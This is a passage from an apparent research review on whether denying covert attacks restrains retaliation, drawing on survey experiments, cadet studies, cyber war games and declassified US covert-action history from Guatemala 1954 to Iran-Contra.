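The analysis may also understate doubt, because the certainty question offered only four answers, from "definitely not responsible" to "definitely responsible". A respondent who was 95 percent sure and one who was 60 percent sure might both choose "probably responsible". If a denial lowered people's certainty from 95 to 60 percent, the analysis would miss the change.

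In the third experiment, the denial reduced support for retaliation by about 2.5 points in total. Doubt about who was responsible accounted for a drop of 5.3 points, and the remainder was a rise of 2.9 points that could easily be due to chance. Taken at face value, the rise means that a denial made people slightly more eager to retaliate if it did not make them doubt who was responsible. Perhaps an obvious lie annoyed them, but this is only a guess, because respondents did not report feeling more insulted after the denial. Reputation accounted for a drop of 1.7 points, and insult for no clear change.

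These results favor the explanation that denial restrains people by creating doubt, even when the evidence is strong. Eyewitnesses, satellite images and foreign intelligence all pointed to Iran, but a flat denial still made some Americans less sure that Iran was responsible. The denial had less effect when the evidence improved, which is harder to explain if it worked mainly by sparing the United States' reputation or pride.

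Trust in the source of the evidence may help explain whom a denial persuades. In the third experiment, the US government supplied some of the evidence. The statistical model in the *Appendix to Denying the Obvious* implies that a denial lowered the index by about 9 points among people who trusted the government least, and that the effect was close to zero among people who mostly trusted it. But the researchers had not preregistered this analysis, and it was one of many they ran, so a few striking results could be due to chance. Trust in government also made no significant difference to how much a denial affected certainty, although we would expect it to if distrust worked by creating doubt.

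### An explosion at a base in Poland

An earlier experiment seemed to show that denial does not restrain the public at all. *The Limits of Plausible Deniability in Ukraine and Beyond* (Pischedda and Cheon, 2023) reports a survey of 854 US residents in May 2022, about three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Respondents read about a major explosion at a NATO base in Poland that supplied weapons to Ukraine. President Putin had warned of "unpredictable consequences" if the deliveries continued. Intelligence agencies and independent analysts considered Russia the likely culprit but had not ruled out an accident. A randomly chosen group read that Russia had claimed responsibility, and the rest read that it had denied responsibility.

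The researchers asked about two military responses, an American air strike on a Russian base in Ukraine and a war against Russian forces there. Support for either response did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, between the groups. But people who read the denial were less willing to meet Putin's demand to stop the weapons deliveries. Denying the attack therefore seemed to weaken Russia's power to coerce, and did not seem to reduce support for retaliation.

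An unclear demand is unlikely to explain this, because every respondent knew what Putin wanted. The denial may have made Russia look weak. Pischedda and Cheon also suggest that a target may expect that an attacker who lies about the attack will also break a promise to stop. The result doesn't show whether respondents saw weakness or dishonesty. Either would matter only to an attacker that wants concessions.

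### Why the results differ

The disagreement with Bloch and McManus is limited to their first two experiments, in which a denial clearly reduced support for both an air strike and war. Their third experiment also found no significant effect on support for either.

Sample size is one possible explanation. A rough calculation, which is not Pischedda and Cheon's own, shows how large an effect their experiment might have missed. Suppose the 854 respondents formed two groups of 427 and answered a yes-or-no question about an air strike. If about half of each group said yes, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be

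√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 427) ≈ 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points.

The margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 6.7 points. If only 30 percent said yes, it would be about 6.1 points. So even if the two groups had given identical answers, a denial might reduce support by as much as 6 or 7 points. If the true reduction were 5 points, an experiment of this size would detect it only about three times in ten, so a finding of "no significant difference" does not mean that the denial had no effect.

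But an effect as large as the one in the first tanker experiment, about 0.58 standard deviations, would have been hard to miss. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) On a comparable scale, two groups of 427 would usually be enough to detect an effect of 0.2. They would have had roughly an even chance of missing the effect in the third tanker experiment, which was only about 0.14. The Polish result is therefore easy to reconcile with the third tanker experiment, but sample size alone can't explain why it differs from the first.

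The difference in questions doesn't seem to explain why the two studies got different results. Bloch and McManus's index includes condemnation and sanctions, which Pischedda and Cheon left out of their measure of escalation, so both studies could be right if a denial affected only those mild responses. But in the first tanker experiment, a denial reduced support most, in percentage terms, for an air strike and war. The *Appendix to Denying the Obvious* also reports a version of the index that gives war four times the weight of condemnation and an air strike three times. With those weights, the effect in the first experiment was still about 14 points.

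If denials work by creating doubt, they should work better when the explosion could have been an accident, which alone would lead us to expect the opposite result. But the possibility of an accident may also have weakened Russia's claim of responsibility. A government can take credit for an accident to look powerful, so some respondents may have wondered whether Russia was bluffing. That would bring the two groups closer together.

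The identity of the attacker is a more promising explanation. Russia has nuclear weapons, and Americans may be reluctant to bomb its forces whatever it says about an explosion in Poland. A denial can't reduce support for war by much if there is little support to begin with. Bloch and McManus had warned that their effect might shrink if the attacker were as strong as the United States. Few Americans were likely to believe Moscow in May 2022, and the difference between Iran and Qatar suggests that a denial has less effect when people distrust the country making it.

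Putin's warning may also have changed what a claim meant. Iran demanded nothing in the tanker story, but in the Polish story a claim confirmed that Russia was willing to carry out its threat. That might make some people want to retaliate and others want to give in. The greater willingness to comply after a claim fits this explanation. If the two reactions roughly canceled out, average support for retaliation would barely change, even though the claim had affected many people.

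Finally, the explosion did not damage American property. The United States has promised to defend Poland, but Americans may feel less insulted by an attack there than by the sinking of their own ships.

The attacker's identity and the fear of a wider war seem to deserve the most weight, but the two studies differ in too many ways to settle the question. A better test would keep the explosion and the evidence the same and vary only the attacker and whether it had made a threat.

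### Official certainty and proxies

Public opinion after an attack depends on what the target's own government says as well as on the attacker's statement. In a survey experiment, *Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin 2023) varied how sure the government said it was about the culprit, how long it took to name one, how much damage the attack did, and whether the attack was cyber or physical. Certainty and timing, which the paper treats together as the "covertness" of an attack, had the largest effect on support for retaliation. The amount of damage made no clear difference, and support was high even after small attacks.

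The finding that damage matters little is surprising because, as Hedgecock and Sukin note, earlier surveys found that the public supported retaliation for cyberattacks that caused casualties but preferred restraint after election interference. If Hedgecock and Sukin are right, an attacker cannot count on public indifference just because it damaged only a few machines.

Their experiment shows that the target's leaders have some control over the pressure they face to retaliate. If they want to avoid retaliating, they can say that the investigation continues, or that they have only moderate confidence in its findings. An outright claim by the attacker would make that very difficult. The value of a denial may therefore depend partly on whether the target's own government wants to use it. The experiment does not show what an admission adds, because the accused government made no response in any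 version of the story.

Attackers can also distance themselves from an attack by working through a proxy, such as a militia they fund and arm. According to Sukin and Hedgecock, Scott Williamson's *Do Proxies Provide Plausible Deniability?* (2023), which reports experiments in three surveys, found that people blamed a state less when it acted through a proxy. But they wanted to retaliate with force against proxies at least as much as against the states that sponsor them.

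So blame and the demand for force do not always decline together. This may be because a proxy gives the public someone else to punish. The sponsor might be content with that, since an air strike on a militia harms it much less than one on its own territory. When a state uses its own agents and denies the attack, the public has no one to punish but the obvious suspect.

### Denial, silence and "no comment"

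The tanker and Polish experiments compare an outright denial with an outright claim of responsibility. Many governments do neither, which is Israel's usual practice. Bloch and McManus considered testing silence and ambiguous statements but chose the simplest comparison for a first study. They expect such statements to restrain the public less than a denial does, because listeners may take them as tacit admissions.

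That prediction follows if denials work mainly by creating doubt, since "no comment" offers no alternative account to believe. But if people retaliate because they resent a state boasting about its sabotage, silence should work nearly as well as a denial, and perhaps better when the denial would be an insulting lie.

The experiments can't show how much an attacker gains by staying silent, because no group read the story without a statement from the attacker. People who read a denial wanted less retaliation than people who read a claim, but we don't know how much of the gap arose because the denial calmed people and how much because the claim angered them. In the first tanker experiment, the average score was about 48 after a denial and 62 after a claim. If the score with no statement would have been 60, a silent attacker would have gained very little compared with one who claimed the attack.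 If it would have been 50, silence would have brought most of the benefit of a denial.

Comparing a denial with a claim of responsibility leaves a serious gap for a state deciding what to say after sabotage, because it does not show whether a denial restrains retaliation enough to justify the risk of being caught in a lie.

### From respondents to governments

Governments usually know more than the public about who attacked them. If much of a denial's effect comes from the doubt it creates, denials should have less direct effect on leaders with good intelligence. They may still affect those leaders indirectly, because voters who doubt the evidence put less pressure on them to retaliate. Bloch and McManus argue that leaders should care about reputation and resent insults at least as much as the public does, so a denial might also influence leaders through those concerns.

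The experiments suggest how much of the effect might remain for people who have no doubts. Excluding the part of the effect that worked through certainty, a denial still lowered the index by 9.6 points in the first experiment and 8.2 points in the second, but had no remaining effect in the third. The first two figures probably include some effect of doubt that the four-answer question did not capture. The third experiment is the better guide for a government that has intercepted the attacker's orders, and it gives little reason to expect that a denial alone would change the leaders' view of retaliation.

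The results may apply more readily to the public in other countries than to governments. In the first experiment, a denial lowered the index by about 13 points among hawkish respondents and 15 among dovish ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bloch and McManus take this as a sign that the effect does not depend on a uniquely American outlook. They also warn that the effect might be smaller in a country weaker than its attacker, where many people would think retaliation too dangerous in any case, and that it matters most in democracies, where leaders must heed public opinion.

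A fictional news report also can't make people as angry as a real attack, as Pischedda and colleagues say of their own experiment. Even the mild anger in that experiment seemed to make people more confident about who was responsible for an unclaimed attack. Real anger could therefore weaken a denial in the target country by removing the doubt it relies on. If so, the tanker experiments exaggerate how well a denial would work after a frightening attack on the respondents' own soil.

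Other conditions could make denials more effective than they were in the surveys. Bloch and McManus expect distrust of governments, experts and news organizations to grow. Most people can't check the technical evidence for a cyberattack, and convincing AI-generated fakes may lead them to doubt real photographs and recordings. Other scholars argue that satellites and smartphones may make operations harder to hide, but states may still be able to deny them easily because of this distrust.

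## Experiments with cadets and officials, and war games

Sukin and Hedgecock surveyed 735 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, about nine in ten of them juniors or seniors. Cadets are preparing to become military officers, who, unlike most of the public, have training in what may follow a retaliatory strike. Each cadet read about an attack in Somalia, where a small American force trains local troops to fight pirates and terrorists. The attackers had crossed the border and killed or wounded four American soldiers and eight Somali civilians.

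The researchers randomly varied who attacked and how. The attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group that Iran sponsored, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor, and it used either armed force or a cyberattack. Cadets then chose their preferred response from a list. They could use an armed strike, a cyberattack or sanctions against either the state or the insurgents, or they could denounce the attack or do nothing. If the story named no sponsor, cadets guessed whether a state was behind the group, and those who suspected one could retaliate against it.

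Nobody in the story claimed or denied the attack. Sukin and Hedgecock treat cyberattacks and proxies as deniable because they put some distance between a government and the damage. They leave the separate effects of silence and outright denial to future research. Their results therefore show how cadets respond to deniable methods, but not how they respond to the lack of an admission.

### How the researchers counted escalation

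A response counted as proportional if it matched the attack in both means and target, as when a cyberattack by insurgents was met with a cyberattack on them. It counted as escalation if it moved from cyber to armed force, or from a proxy to the state behind it, even if it was milder in the other respect. For example, a cadet who wanted an armed strike on insurgents after a cyberattack by Iran's army was choosing escalation. Sanctions, denunciation and doing nothing counted as de-escalation.

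By this measure, 40.7 percent of cadets escalated after a cyberattack and 5.0 percent after an armed attack. The figure was 27.5 percent when insurgents attacked and 13.5 percent when the Iranian army did. Sukin and Hedgecock conclude that deniable attacks make escalation more likely but less intense.

Their explanation relies on the strategist Herman Kahn's escalation ladder, in which each rung is a more intense action than the one below. States hesitate near the top because one more step may mean a ruinous war. Near the bottom, a step up carries little risk, and a target that doesn't take it may lead the attacker to expect that small attacks will go unpunished. Deniable attacks sit on the lower rungs, so a state can respond with something stronger and still be far from war.

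The cadets' list of responses also made escalation more likely from the lower rungs, because its most intense option was an armed strike on a state. If Iran's army had already made an armed attack, cadets could not choose anything higher, whereas a real government could bomb more targets or invade. Sukin and Hedgecock acknowledge this problem, but they argue that real escalation ladders also have a top, and they compare the cadets' choices with random picks.

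| Attack | Would escalate if choosing at random | Actually escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Armed, by the Iranian army | 0% | 0% |
| Cyber, by the Iranian army | 29% | about 27% |
| Armed, by the Iranian-sponsored group | 29% | 9% |
| Cyber, by the Iranian-sponsored group | 43% | 54% |

Sukin and Hedgecock report the figures for the sponsored group. The army figures follow from their coding rules and the overall figure of 13.5 percent, assuming that half the cadets in that group read about each kind of attack.

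The cadets clearly weren't choosing at random, since they escalated somewhat more often than chance predicts after the sponsored group's cyberattack and much less often after its armed attack. But after attacks by the army, their escalation rate was almost exactly the 14 percent or so that random choice would produce. The lower rate after army attacks is therefore weak evidence that proxies provoke more escalation than regular troops do.

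A fixed preference among the cadets is a more worrying alternative than random choice. If every cadet wanted an armed strike on insurgents whatever had happened, the coding would record 100 percent escalation after cyberattacks and none after armed attacks, even though the kind of attack had no effect on their choices. The comparison with chance can't rule this out, because such cadets wouldn't be choosing at random.

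The cadets did adjust their responses to the type of attack. Only 12 percent answered an armed attack with a cyberattack, and cyber responses were about 32 percentage points more common after cyberattacks. But a third of cadets answered a cyberattack with armed force, and some of them might have wanted armed force after any attack. The researchers got similar results when they looked only at the means or only at the target. These checks don't rule out that possibility, because armed force is still the highest level on the scale for means.

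For the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019), Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano surveyed about 3,000 adults in the United States, Russia and Israel about a crisis between two invented nuclear-armed rivals. Respondents said directly whether their side should de-escalate, respond proportionally or escalate. They could choose escalation after any kind of attack, which avoids the problem with the cadets' list. Between 8 and 11 percent of Americans chose to escalate in every version of the crisis, and it made no clear difference whether the crisis began with a cyber incident. The comparison with West Point is loose, since these were ordinary adults reading about imaginary countries, but it suggests that much of the gap between 40.7 and 5.0 percent comes from where the cadets' list ended.

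### Who gets hit

The finding that deniable methods soften retaliation is more reliable, because readers can check it against the cadets' choices without relying on any coding of escalation. When Iran's army attacked, 27 percent of the cadets wanted an armed strike on Iran, compared with 7 percent when the Iranian-sponsored group attacked. When the story named no sponsor, 72 percent wanted to retaliate against the insurgents and 8 percent against the state they suspected.

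The attacker's identity mattered more than the means of attack. After adjusting for cadets' backgrounds and opinions, Sukin and Hedgecock estimate that support for an armed strike on a state was about 8 points lower after a cyberattack than after an armed attack, and about 21 points lower when the attack was attributed to the sponsored group instead of the army.

Doubt about the sponsor doesn't seem to explain this. Of the cadets who read about the sponsored group, 71 percent thought its ties to Iran were strong, though they could still have wondered whether Iran had ordered this attack. Cadets explained their choices mostly in terms of proportion, deterrence and the danger of a larger war. One thought that hitting the group would get "the point across in the safest manner".

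A few of the cadets' explanations resemble the third-party cover theory. One cadet wrote that the United States couldn't necessarily prove Iran's backing and would look "in the wrong" if it attacked Iran. Sukin and Hedgecock describe such answers as relatively rare. Their rarity is weak evidence against the theory, because cadets answering a questionnaire have no allies to persuade.

The cadets had a proxy to punish, so the fall from 27 to 7 percent is probably larger than a government would get by merely refusing to admit a bombing by its own agents.

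### Visible acts and admitted acts

Experts also seem to judge an attack partly by how openly it happens. In *Evaluating Escalation*, Lin-Greenberg (2023) surveyed foreign policy experts in several countries and used their answers to build an escalation ladder, on which more visible and more physically present actions ranked higher. Sukin and Hedgecock, who describe the respondents as political elites in the United States, Singapore and India, infer that two equally damaging attacks can rank differently if one is more deniable.

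Highly visible acts can go unacknowledged. If experts care mainly about visibility, an attacker can make sabotage seem less intense by using malware instead of explosives. Using explosives and keeping quiet would have much less effect. Lin-Greenberg's ladder shows how experts rank actions, which may not match what they would do if someone attacked their own country.

### War games with known attackers

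In a war game, players act as a government in an invented crisis and debate what to do. This discussion makes a war game closer to real decision-making than a questionnaire answered alone. Schneider's *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* (2018) compares six games that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016, each with 150 to 200 government experts and senior leaders. The adversary and the severity of the crisis varied between games.

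The enemy launched large cyberattacks in every game, and the organizers told players who was responsible, but none of the American teams chose to respond. One player explained that "this is cyber—it's different psychologically". In five of the games, the players themselves used cyberweapons only after conventional weapons had caused destruction, and they were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to launch a cyberattack.

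Doubt cannot explain this restraint, since the players knew who had attacked them. Schneider offers two other explanations. The United States may be strong enough to absorb a cyberattack without retaliating, in which case a weaker target might be less patient. Alternatively, a virtual attack may not trigger the gut reaction people have to physical danger. If so, sabotage that leaves a burning building would provoke a different reaction, even if the attacker were equally silent about both.

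The cadets were far more willing to retaliate, but they faced different conditions. The cyberattack they read about had killed or wounded Americans, Iran has no nuclear weapons, and they had no colleagues in the room to raise objections. Schneider's teams were also handling wider crises in which armed fighting had usually begun, so teams that chose not to answer the cyberattacks were usually still fighting the enemy in other ways.

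Doubt slowed players down in games where the attacker's identity was disputed. In one game involving Russia, recounted in The Republic of Agora (2025), a private security firm blamed the Russian government, another firm blamed independent hackers, and the US National Security Agency had not reached a conclusion. Players who were less sure that a government was responsible responded more slowly and tentatively. But the attack was severe enough that some wanted to accuse Russia and start retaliating before they were certain.

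The target's options for responding may also matter. For *How Cyber Operations can Reduce Escalation Pressures* (2024), Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt ran games between equally powerful rivals, randomly varying whether the crisis involved a cyberattack and whether players could respond with one. Players escalated less when they had cyber options. Without them, they turned to conventional force, whether or not a cyberattack had started the crisis. A target with quiet means of its own can thus respond without a public confrontation. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the US government, had objected that the research designs in Jensen and Valeriano's earlier work could not test their claim that cyber operations calm crises. Randomly assigning the options is a better design, but a player's choice of a cyber response still doesn't show how the other side would react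 to it.

Targets may also tolerate cyberattacks because they have stopped trying to prevent them. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) reports on Tantalus, a game with 1,090 players in 394 sessions. Players chose an action, saw any threats from their opponents, and could then change their minds. Threats stopped planned cyberattacks about as often as they stopped planned armed attacks. Yet players made threats far less often when they faced a possible cyberattack, apparently because they thought such attacks were inevitable.

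### Does training make the admission matter less?

None of these researchers randomly varied whether the attacker admitted the attack, so they couldn't measure how much officials care about an admission. They did find that people with military or government experience respond to other things. Cadets reacted strongly to who attacked and noticeably to how. We don't know whether it matters who was hit, because the victims were the same in every version of the Somalia story.

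In Bloch and McManus's experiments, a denial had little effect on the public once the evidence was overwhelming. Schneider's war-game players also knew who the attacker was, because the organizers had told them, but they still held back. Their restraint did not depend on a denial, which weakens the argument that silence prevents retaliation after real cyberattacks.

Despite their training, more than 60 percent of the cadets agreed that anyone who kills Americans deserves to be killed, and the more vengeful cadets were more likely to escalate. Most still avoided the strongest option. A fair test of how an admission affects retaliation would give officials conclusive evidence that Iran's own agents had bombed an American site and change only what Iran said about it. Any difference in the officials' responses would then be due to Iran's statement, because there would be no proxy to punish and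 no doubt about who was responsible.

### What attackers expect from secrecy

Players planning an attack seemed to trust secrecy a good deal. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a game with 580 players in 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equal rival. They randomly gave each team a cyberweapon that could cut the rival's leaders off from their nuclear forces, a warning that its own forces were vulnerable to such an attack, both, or neither. The briefing described the weapon as "relatively covert" but warned that the victim might eventually find out who had used it.

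In a milder crisis, 45 percent of the teams that had the weapon and no weakness of their own used it. After the rival invaded, 82 percent of such teams used it, as did 92 percent of the teams that had both the weapon and the weakness. About 30 percent of the teams without the weapon included it in their plans anyway.

Many players called the weapon less escalatory, particularly because it was less visible than an air strike or an invasion. Some also wanted the rival to get the message. One team wrote, "Try to keep undercover, but our goal is to show we can defend ourselves." Schneider and colleagues think the players were overconfident. Teams with the weapon were also more likely to plan air or naval strikes on the rival's nuclear forces. After the invasion, 21 percent of teams with only the weapon used nuclear weapons, compared with 11 percent of those that also had the weakness and none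 of the teams without the weapon. No opposing team responded to these attacks, so the game did not test whether secrecy would restrain a government that had just lost control of its nuclear arsenal.

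## Declassified records: plausible deniability in US covert action

US planners also trusted secrecy, and declassified files show what they expected from it. Their doctrine of plausible denial goes back to NSC 10/2, a directive that President Truman's National Security Council issued on June 18, 1948. It put the CIA in charge of covert operations against hostile states. According to the State Department's *Note on U.S. Covert Actions*, the permitted methods included propaganda, economic warfare, help for guerrillas, and "preventive direct action", which covered sabotage and demolition.

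Every operation had to hide American responsibility from "unauthorized persons" and, if it was uncovered anyway, allow the government to "plausibly disclaim any responsibility". To meet the second requirement, planners needed foreign weapons, intermediaries and a story that put the blame elsewhere. The directive did not specify who had to find the disclaimer plausible, although Soviet intelligence, the United Nations and American voters would all be unauthorized persons and some would be harder to fool than others.

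### Guatemala, 1954

President Eisenhower's National Security Council repeated the test in a new directive in March 1954. By then the CIA was preparing to overthrow Jacobo Arbenz, the elected president of Guatemala, whose land reforms and communist appointees had alarmed Washington. Joseph and Malis, whose model of cover stories draws on the operation, describe a plan to train and arm 480 Guatemalans in neighboring countries. The CIA did not expect so small a force to win by fighting, so it hoped to use propaganda, threats and bribes to convince Arbenz's supporters that defending him was futile.

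A planning document from late 1953 defined success as removing Arbenz "with plausible denial of United States or CIA participation". Yet the planners doubted people would believe the denial. A National Security Council memo predicted the United States would probably get the credit for any major effort against Arbenz. Frank Wisner, who ran the CIA's covert operations, warned that a strong circumstantial case could do as much harm as documents. He also thought many Latin Americans would see American involvement in any uprising, "whether or not sponsored by the US".

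In January 1954 Guatemala publicly accused the "Government of the North" of backing a plot and produced copies of letters as proof. The State Department refused to "dignify" the charges. In April Henry Holland, the department's senior official for Latin America, argued for delaying the operation after security officers had found recording devices in the homes of CIA staff and Arbenz had come across signs of an American scheme to plant a fake cache of Soviet weapons. Wisner replied that the enemy probably had no "irrefutable evidence", and the operation went ahead. In practice, he had lowered the standard from a denial that people would believe to one that nobody could disprove.

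Arbenz resigned on June 27. Joseph and Malis conclude that Eisenhower kept enough deniability to avoid a backlash, partly because officials could credit the result to open pressure, such as a naval blockade and diplomacy in the Organization of American States. Their account of the planners' motives relies partly on inference, since only summary minutes survive from the April debate. Their claim that he avoided a backlash also seems generous, because crowds in several Latin American capitals protested against the United States that June. The outcome is weak evidence on whether denial prevents retaliation, because Guatemala had no realistic way to retaliate. The planners worried about their country's reputation. The CIA did not officially acknowledge the operation until the early 1990s.

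### The U-2, 1960

From 1956 the CIA flew U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union, a country able to retaliate, at altitudes its fighters and missiles could not reach. Soviet radar tracked the planes from the start, and Moscow protested, but Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had little wish to publicize flights that his forces could not stop. NSC 10/2 had excluded espionage from its definition of covert operations, but officials relied on the same kind of denial for these flights.

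On May 1, 1960, a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 flown by Francis Gary Powers. American officials had assumed that no pilot would survive such a crash and had prepared a cover story, which was discredited within a week.

| Date | What happened | What Washington could still deny |
|---|---|---|
| May 5 | Khrushchev announces that Soviet forces have shot down an American plane, without mentioning the pilot. NASA, the American space agency, says a weather plane may have strayed from Turkey. | That the plane was spying |
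| May 7 | Khrushchev reveals that Powers is alive and has talked. The State Department concedes that there probably was a spy flight, but says nobody in Washington authorized it. | That the president was involved |
| May 9–11 | Secretary of State Christian Herter says the flights were part of a program under presidential orders. Eisenhower then publicly defends them as a "distasteful but vital necessity". | Nothing of importance |

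The leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France were due to meet in Paris on May 16. Khrushchev came, but demanded that Eisenhower condemn the flights, renounce them and punish those responsible. Eisenhower said he had suspended the flights and would not resume them, but he refused to apologize. Khrushchev walked out, and the summit collapsed.

The government lost two kinds of deniability, several days apart. The political scientist Michael Poznansky, whose work Joseph and Malis draw on, distinguishes state deniability, which lets a country disclaim an operation, from executive deniability, which lets its leader disclaim any part in the decision. After May 7 the United States had lost the first but still had the second. Khrushchev offered to help preserve it, saying he was willing to believe the president had known nothing.

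The U-2 is therefore one of the better cases for the view that an admission can itself do damage. Moscow had known about the flights for nearly four years without breaking off diplomacy. The flights had, if anything, become less of a strategic threat, because Soviet missiles could now reach the plane. Khrushchev had built his policy on getting along with Eisenhower, and he could defend that policy more easily if he could blame Powers's flight on reckless subordinates. In his memoirs, he said Eisenhower's admission had made it impossible to spare him.

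But the shootdown changed more than Eisenhower's statement did. It gave Khrushchev a prisoner and a wreck, and he chose to display both. Soviet hard-liners and his Chinese allies could then ask why he was still going to Paris. He may also have concluded that the summit would bring him nothing on Berlin and used the U-2 as a convenient excuse. His memoirs can't settle this, because in them he blames someone else for a failure of his own diplomacy.

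Eisenhower accepted responsibility for past flights, but Herter's statement also suggested that more would follow. The prospect of more flights raised the Soviet Union's strategic stake. By the time Eisenhower promised in Paris to stop them, Khrushchev had already taken a public position. If Eisenhower had admitted the flights and ended them in the same speech, the case would be a much better test of what an admission does on its own.

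Eisenhower could hardly keep denying everything while Powers was in a Moscow prison. He could have blamed the CIA and dismissed its director, Allen Dulles. But he would then have seemed unaware that his own agency was sending planes over a nuclear-armed rival, and that apparent loss of control might have frightened Moscow more than the truth. Blaming the CIA could plausibly have saved the summit, but this is far from certain.

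The damage was also diplomatic. Khrushchev threatened the foreign bases that the planes used but did not attack them. The case is therefore better evidence of how an admission affects negotiations than of whether it leads to air strikes.

### The Bay of Pigs, 1961

Eleven months later, about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba. Newspapers had been reporting on their camps in Florida and Guatemala since at least January. The CIA's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, later wrote that plausible denial had become "a pathetic illusion".

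President Kennedy made military decisions about the Bay of Pigs invasion to protect US deniability. He had planners move the landing to a more remote beach so that it would look less like an American invasion. Two days before the landing, exile pilots bombed Cuban airfields in planes painted to look like Cuba's own, and one of them flew to Miami posing as a defector. Reporters soon noticed that the nose of his plane didn't match those of Cuba's planes. As the cover story failed, Kennedy called off a second strike, and the surviving Cuban aircraft sank the exiles' supply ships. The second strike might not have saved the invasion, since Castro's army was far larger, but Kennedy had reduced the operation's chance of success to protect a denial that hardly anyone believed.

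Writing in the CIA's own journal, Warner (2019, *A Matter of Trust*) attributes such failures to scale. Covert operations have to stay small to stay secret, and large ones that come to light bring their sponsors "failure and notoriety". Warner argues that an operation usually needs deniability only until it has done its work. This suits a single act of sabotage better than an invasion, since a bombing may need to stay secret for only a night. But such brief deniability may offer less protection against retaliation, which comes after the damage. According to Cormac and Aldrich, a British cabinet secretary complained after the Second World War that operations had to stay deniable for much longer in peacetime than in wartime.

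Kennedy publicly accepted responsibility for the Bay of Pigs invasion within days. His approval rating rose to 82 percent, which astonished him. Khrushchev protested angrily but still met Kennedy in Vienna six weeks later. So a president could admit to something much more violent than a spy flight without ruining the next summit. The comparison with 1960 is imperfect, because the exiles had attacked a Soviet ally and lost, but it makes it harder to argue that Eisenhower's admission was enough by itself to end the Paris summit.

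### Protecting the president

NSC 10/2 referred to the government's responsibility but not the president's. In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church, which was investigating CIA plots to kill foreign leaders, traced how officials had expanded plausible deniability. The Church Committee's *Covert Action as a Vehicle for Foreign Policy Implementation* says that a doctrine meant to protect the country and its agents had grown to "mask decisions of the President and his senior staff members".

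The committee described how a group of senior officials from the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA reviewed proposals, so that some never reached the president. The senators called this group a "circuit breaker". The committee also described officials using euphemisms so that a president could later say truthfully that nobody had told him about a killing. Minutes from Eisenhower's time refer to "getting rid of" Patrice Lumumba, the Congolese prime minister. Dulles took such language to mean that his superiors wanted an assassination, though they may have meant something milder.

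Vague orders can protect a president while leaving subordinates to guess. Richard Helms, a senior CIA official, did not tell the agency's director, John McCone, about a plot to have gangsters poison Fidel Castro. Helms assumed that somebody had already authorized it. The Church Committee could not establish whether any president had. In its *Findings and Conclusions*, the committee said the muddled evidence might reflect either a real loss of control or a "successful 'plausible denial'".

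Rival intelligence services, journalists and captured equipment can all expose a state's role in an operation, but exposing a leader's role usually takes insiders or the papers they kept. The two kinds of deniability also pose different problems for a democracy, because a president can hide an operation from other countries and still answer for it to Congress in private, while executive deniability is a way to avoid answering to anyone.

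Congress had begun to restrict executive deniability before the committee reported. The Hughes-Ryan amendment of 1974 barred the CIA from spending money on a covert action unless the president had found it important to national security and informed Congress. The president's formal decision is called a finding. A 1980 law reduced the number of committees entitled to hear about findings but still required the president to make them.

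In the Iran-Contra affair, officials worked around these rules. In 1985 and 1986 the Reagan administration secretly sold weapons to Iran, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon. White House staff passed some of the proceeds to the Contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, although Congress had cut off military aid to the rebels. John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, testified in July 1987 that he had approved the transfer and deliberately not told the president, to give him "some future deniability". He also admitted tearing up a finding in which Reagan had retroactively approved an arms shipment, because he thought the document would be embarrassing.

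Congress responded with a 1991 law that requires presidents to put findings in writing, within 48 hours in an emergency, and forbids them to approve an operation retroactively. The law covers the whole government, so White House staff can't avoid it by running an operation without the CIA. It also contains the current statutory definition of covert action, which still allows the United States to hide its role from the rest of the world.

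By making presidents accountable, Congress's reforms also made it harder for them to use a scapegoat to calm a crisis. In 1960 Khrushchev could offer to blame Eisenhower's subordinates. If an American covert action came to light today, a target that knew American law would have good reason to assume that the president had authorized it.

### Open debates about secret wars

Cormac and Aldrich argue that plausible deniability "barely existed even in its supposed heyday". The first book about the CIA appeared in 1953 and described its operations in Europe. Since former Soviet-bloc archives opened, historians have found that Soviet intelligence knew about many supposedly secret Western operations. Some covert armies had as many as 40,000 people, and Cormac and Aldrich say these achieved only a "pantomime secrecy".

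The Contras fit this description well. Congress debated aid to them in public, voted to restrict it and then to end it, and in 1986 approved $100 million. The campaign also included sabotage, and early in 1984 the CIA had mines laid in Nicaragua's harbors. Edgar Chamorro, a Contra spokesman, later said that a CIA officer had woken him at two in the morning with a press release in which the Contras said they had laid the mines. By April newspapers had reported the CIA's role, and the Senate condemned the mining by 84 votes to 12. Nicaragua was too weak to strike back at the United States, so it sued at the International Court of Justice and won.

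The mining shows that a government can keep state deniability for a single attack for a few months, even when everyone knows it is sponsoring the wider war. People knew that Washington paid the Contras, but they did not know who had laid these mines.

Aid to the Afghan rebels who fought the Soviet army in the 1980s was even less secret. Reagan hinted at it openly, and American senators toured the border region. In 1980 Britain's foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, refused to deny that British intelligence was sending weapons. One of his officials wrote that a denial would reduce the Soviet incentive to look for a political solution and expose the government to criticism at home. Britain was hinting at more than it was doing. The official's explanation is good evidence for Cormac and Aldrich's claim that leaders sometimes want people to see through the secrecy, because it records the government's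 reasoning at the time. Kennedy's popularity after the Bay of Pigs is weaker evidence, since he neither wanted nor expected the exposure.

To keep its role in Afghanistan deniable, the CIA for years mostly supplied the rebels with Soviet-designed weapons, which they could plausibly have captured. Some officials opposed sending Stinger anti-aircraft missiles because they were unmistakably American and might provoke Moscow to attack Pakistan, which passed the weapons to the rebels. The missiles arrived in 1986 anyway. Soviet and Afghan government forces continued to raid Pakistani territory, and Afghan agents planted bombs in Pakistani cities, but the Soviet army did not invade.

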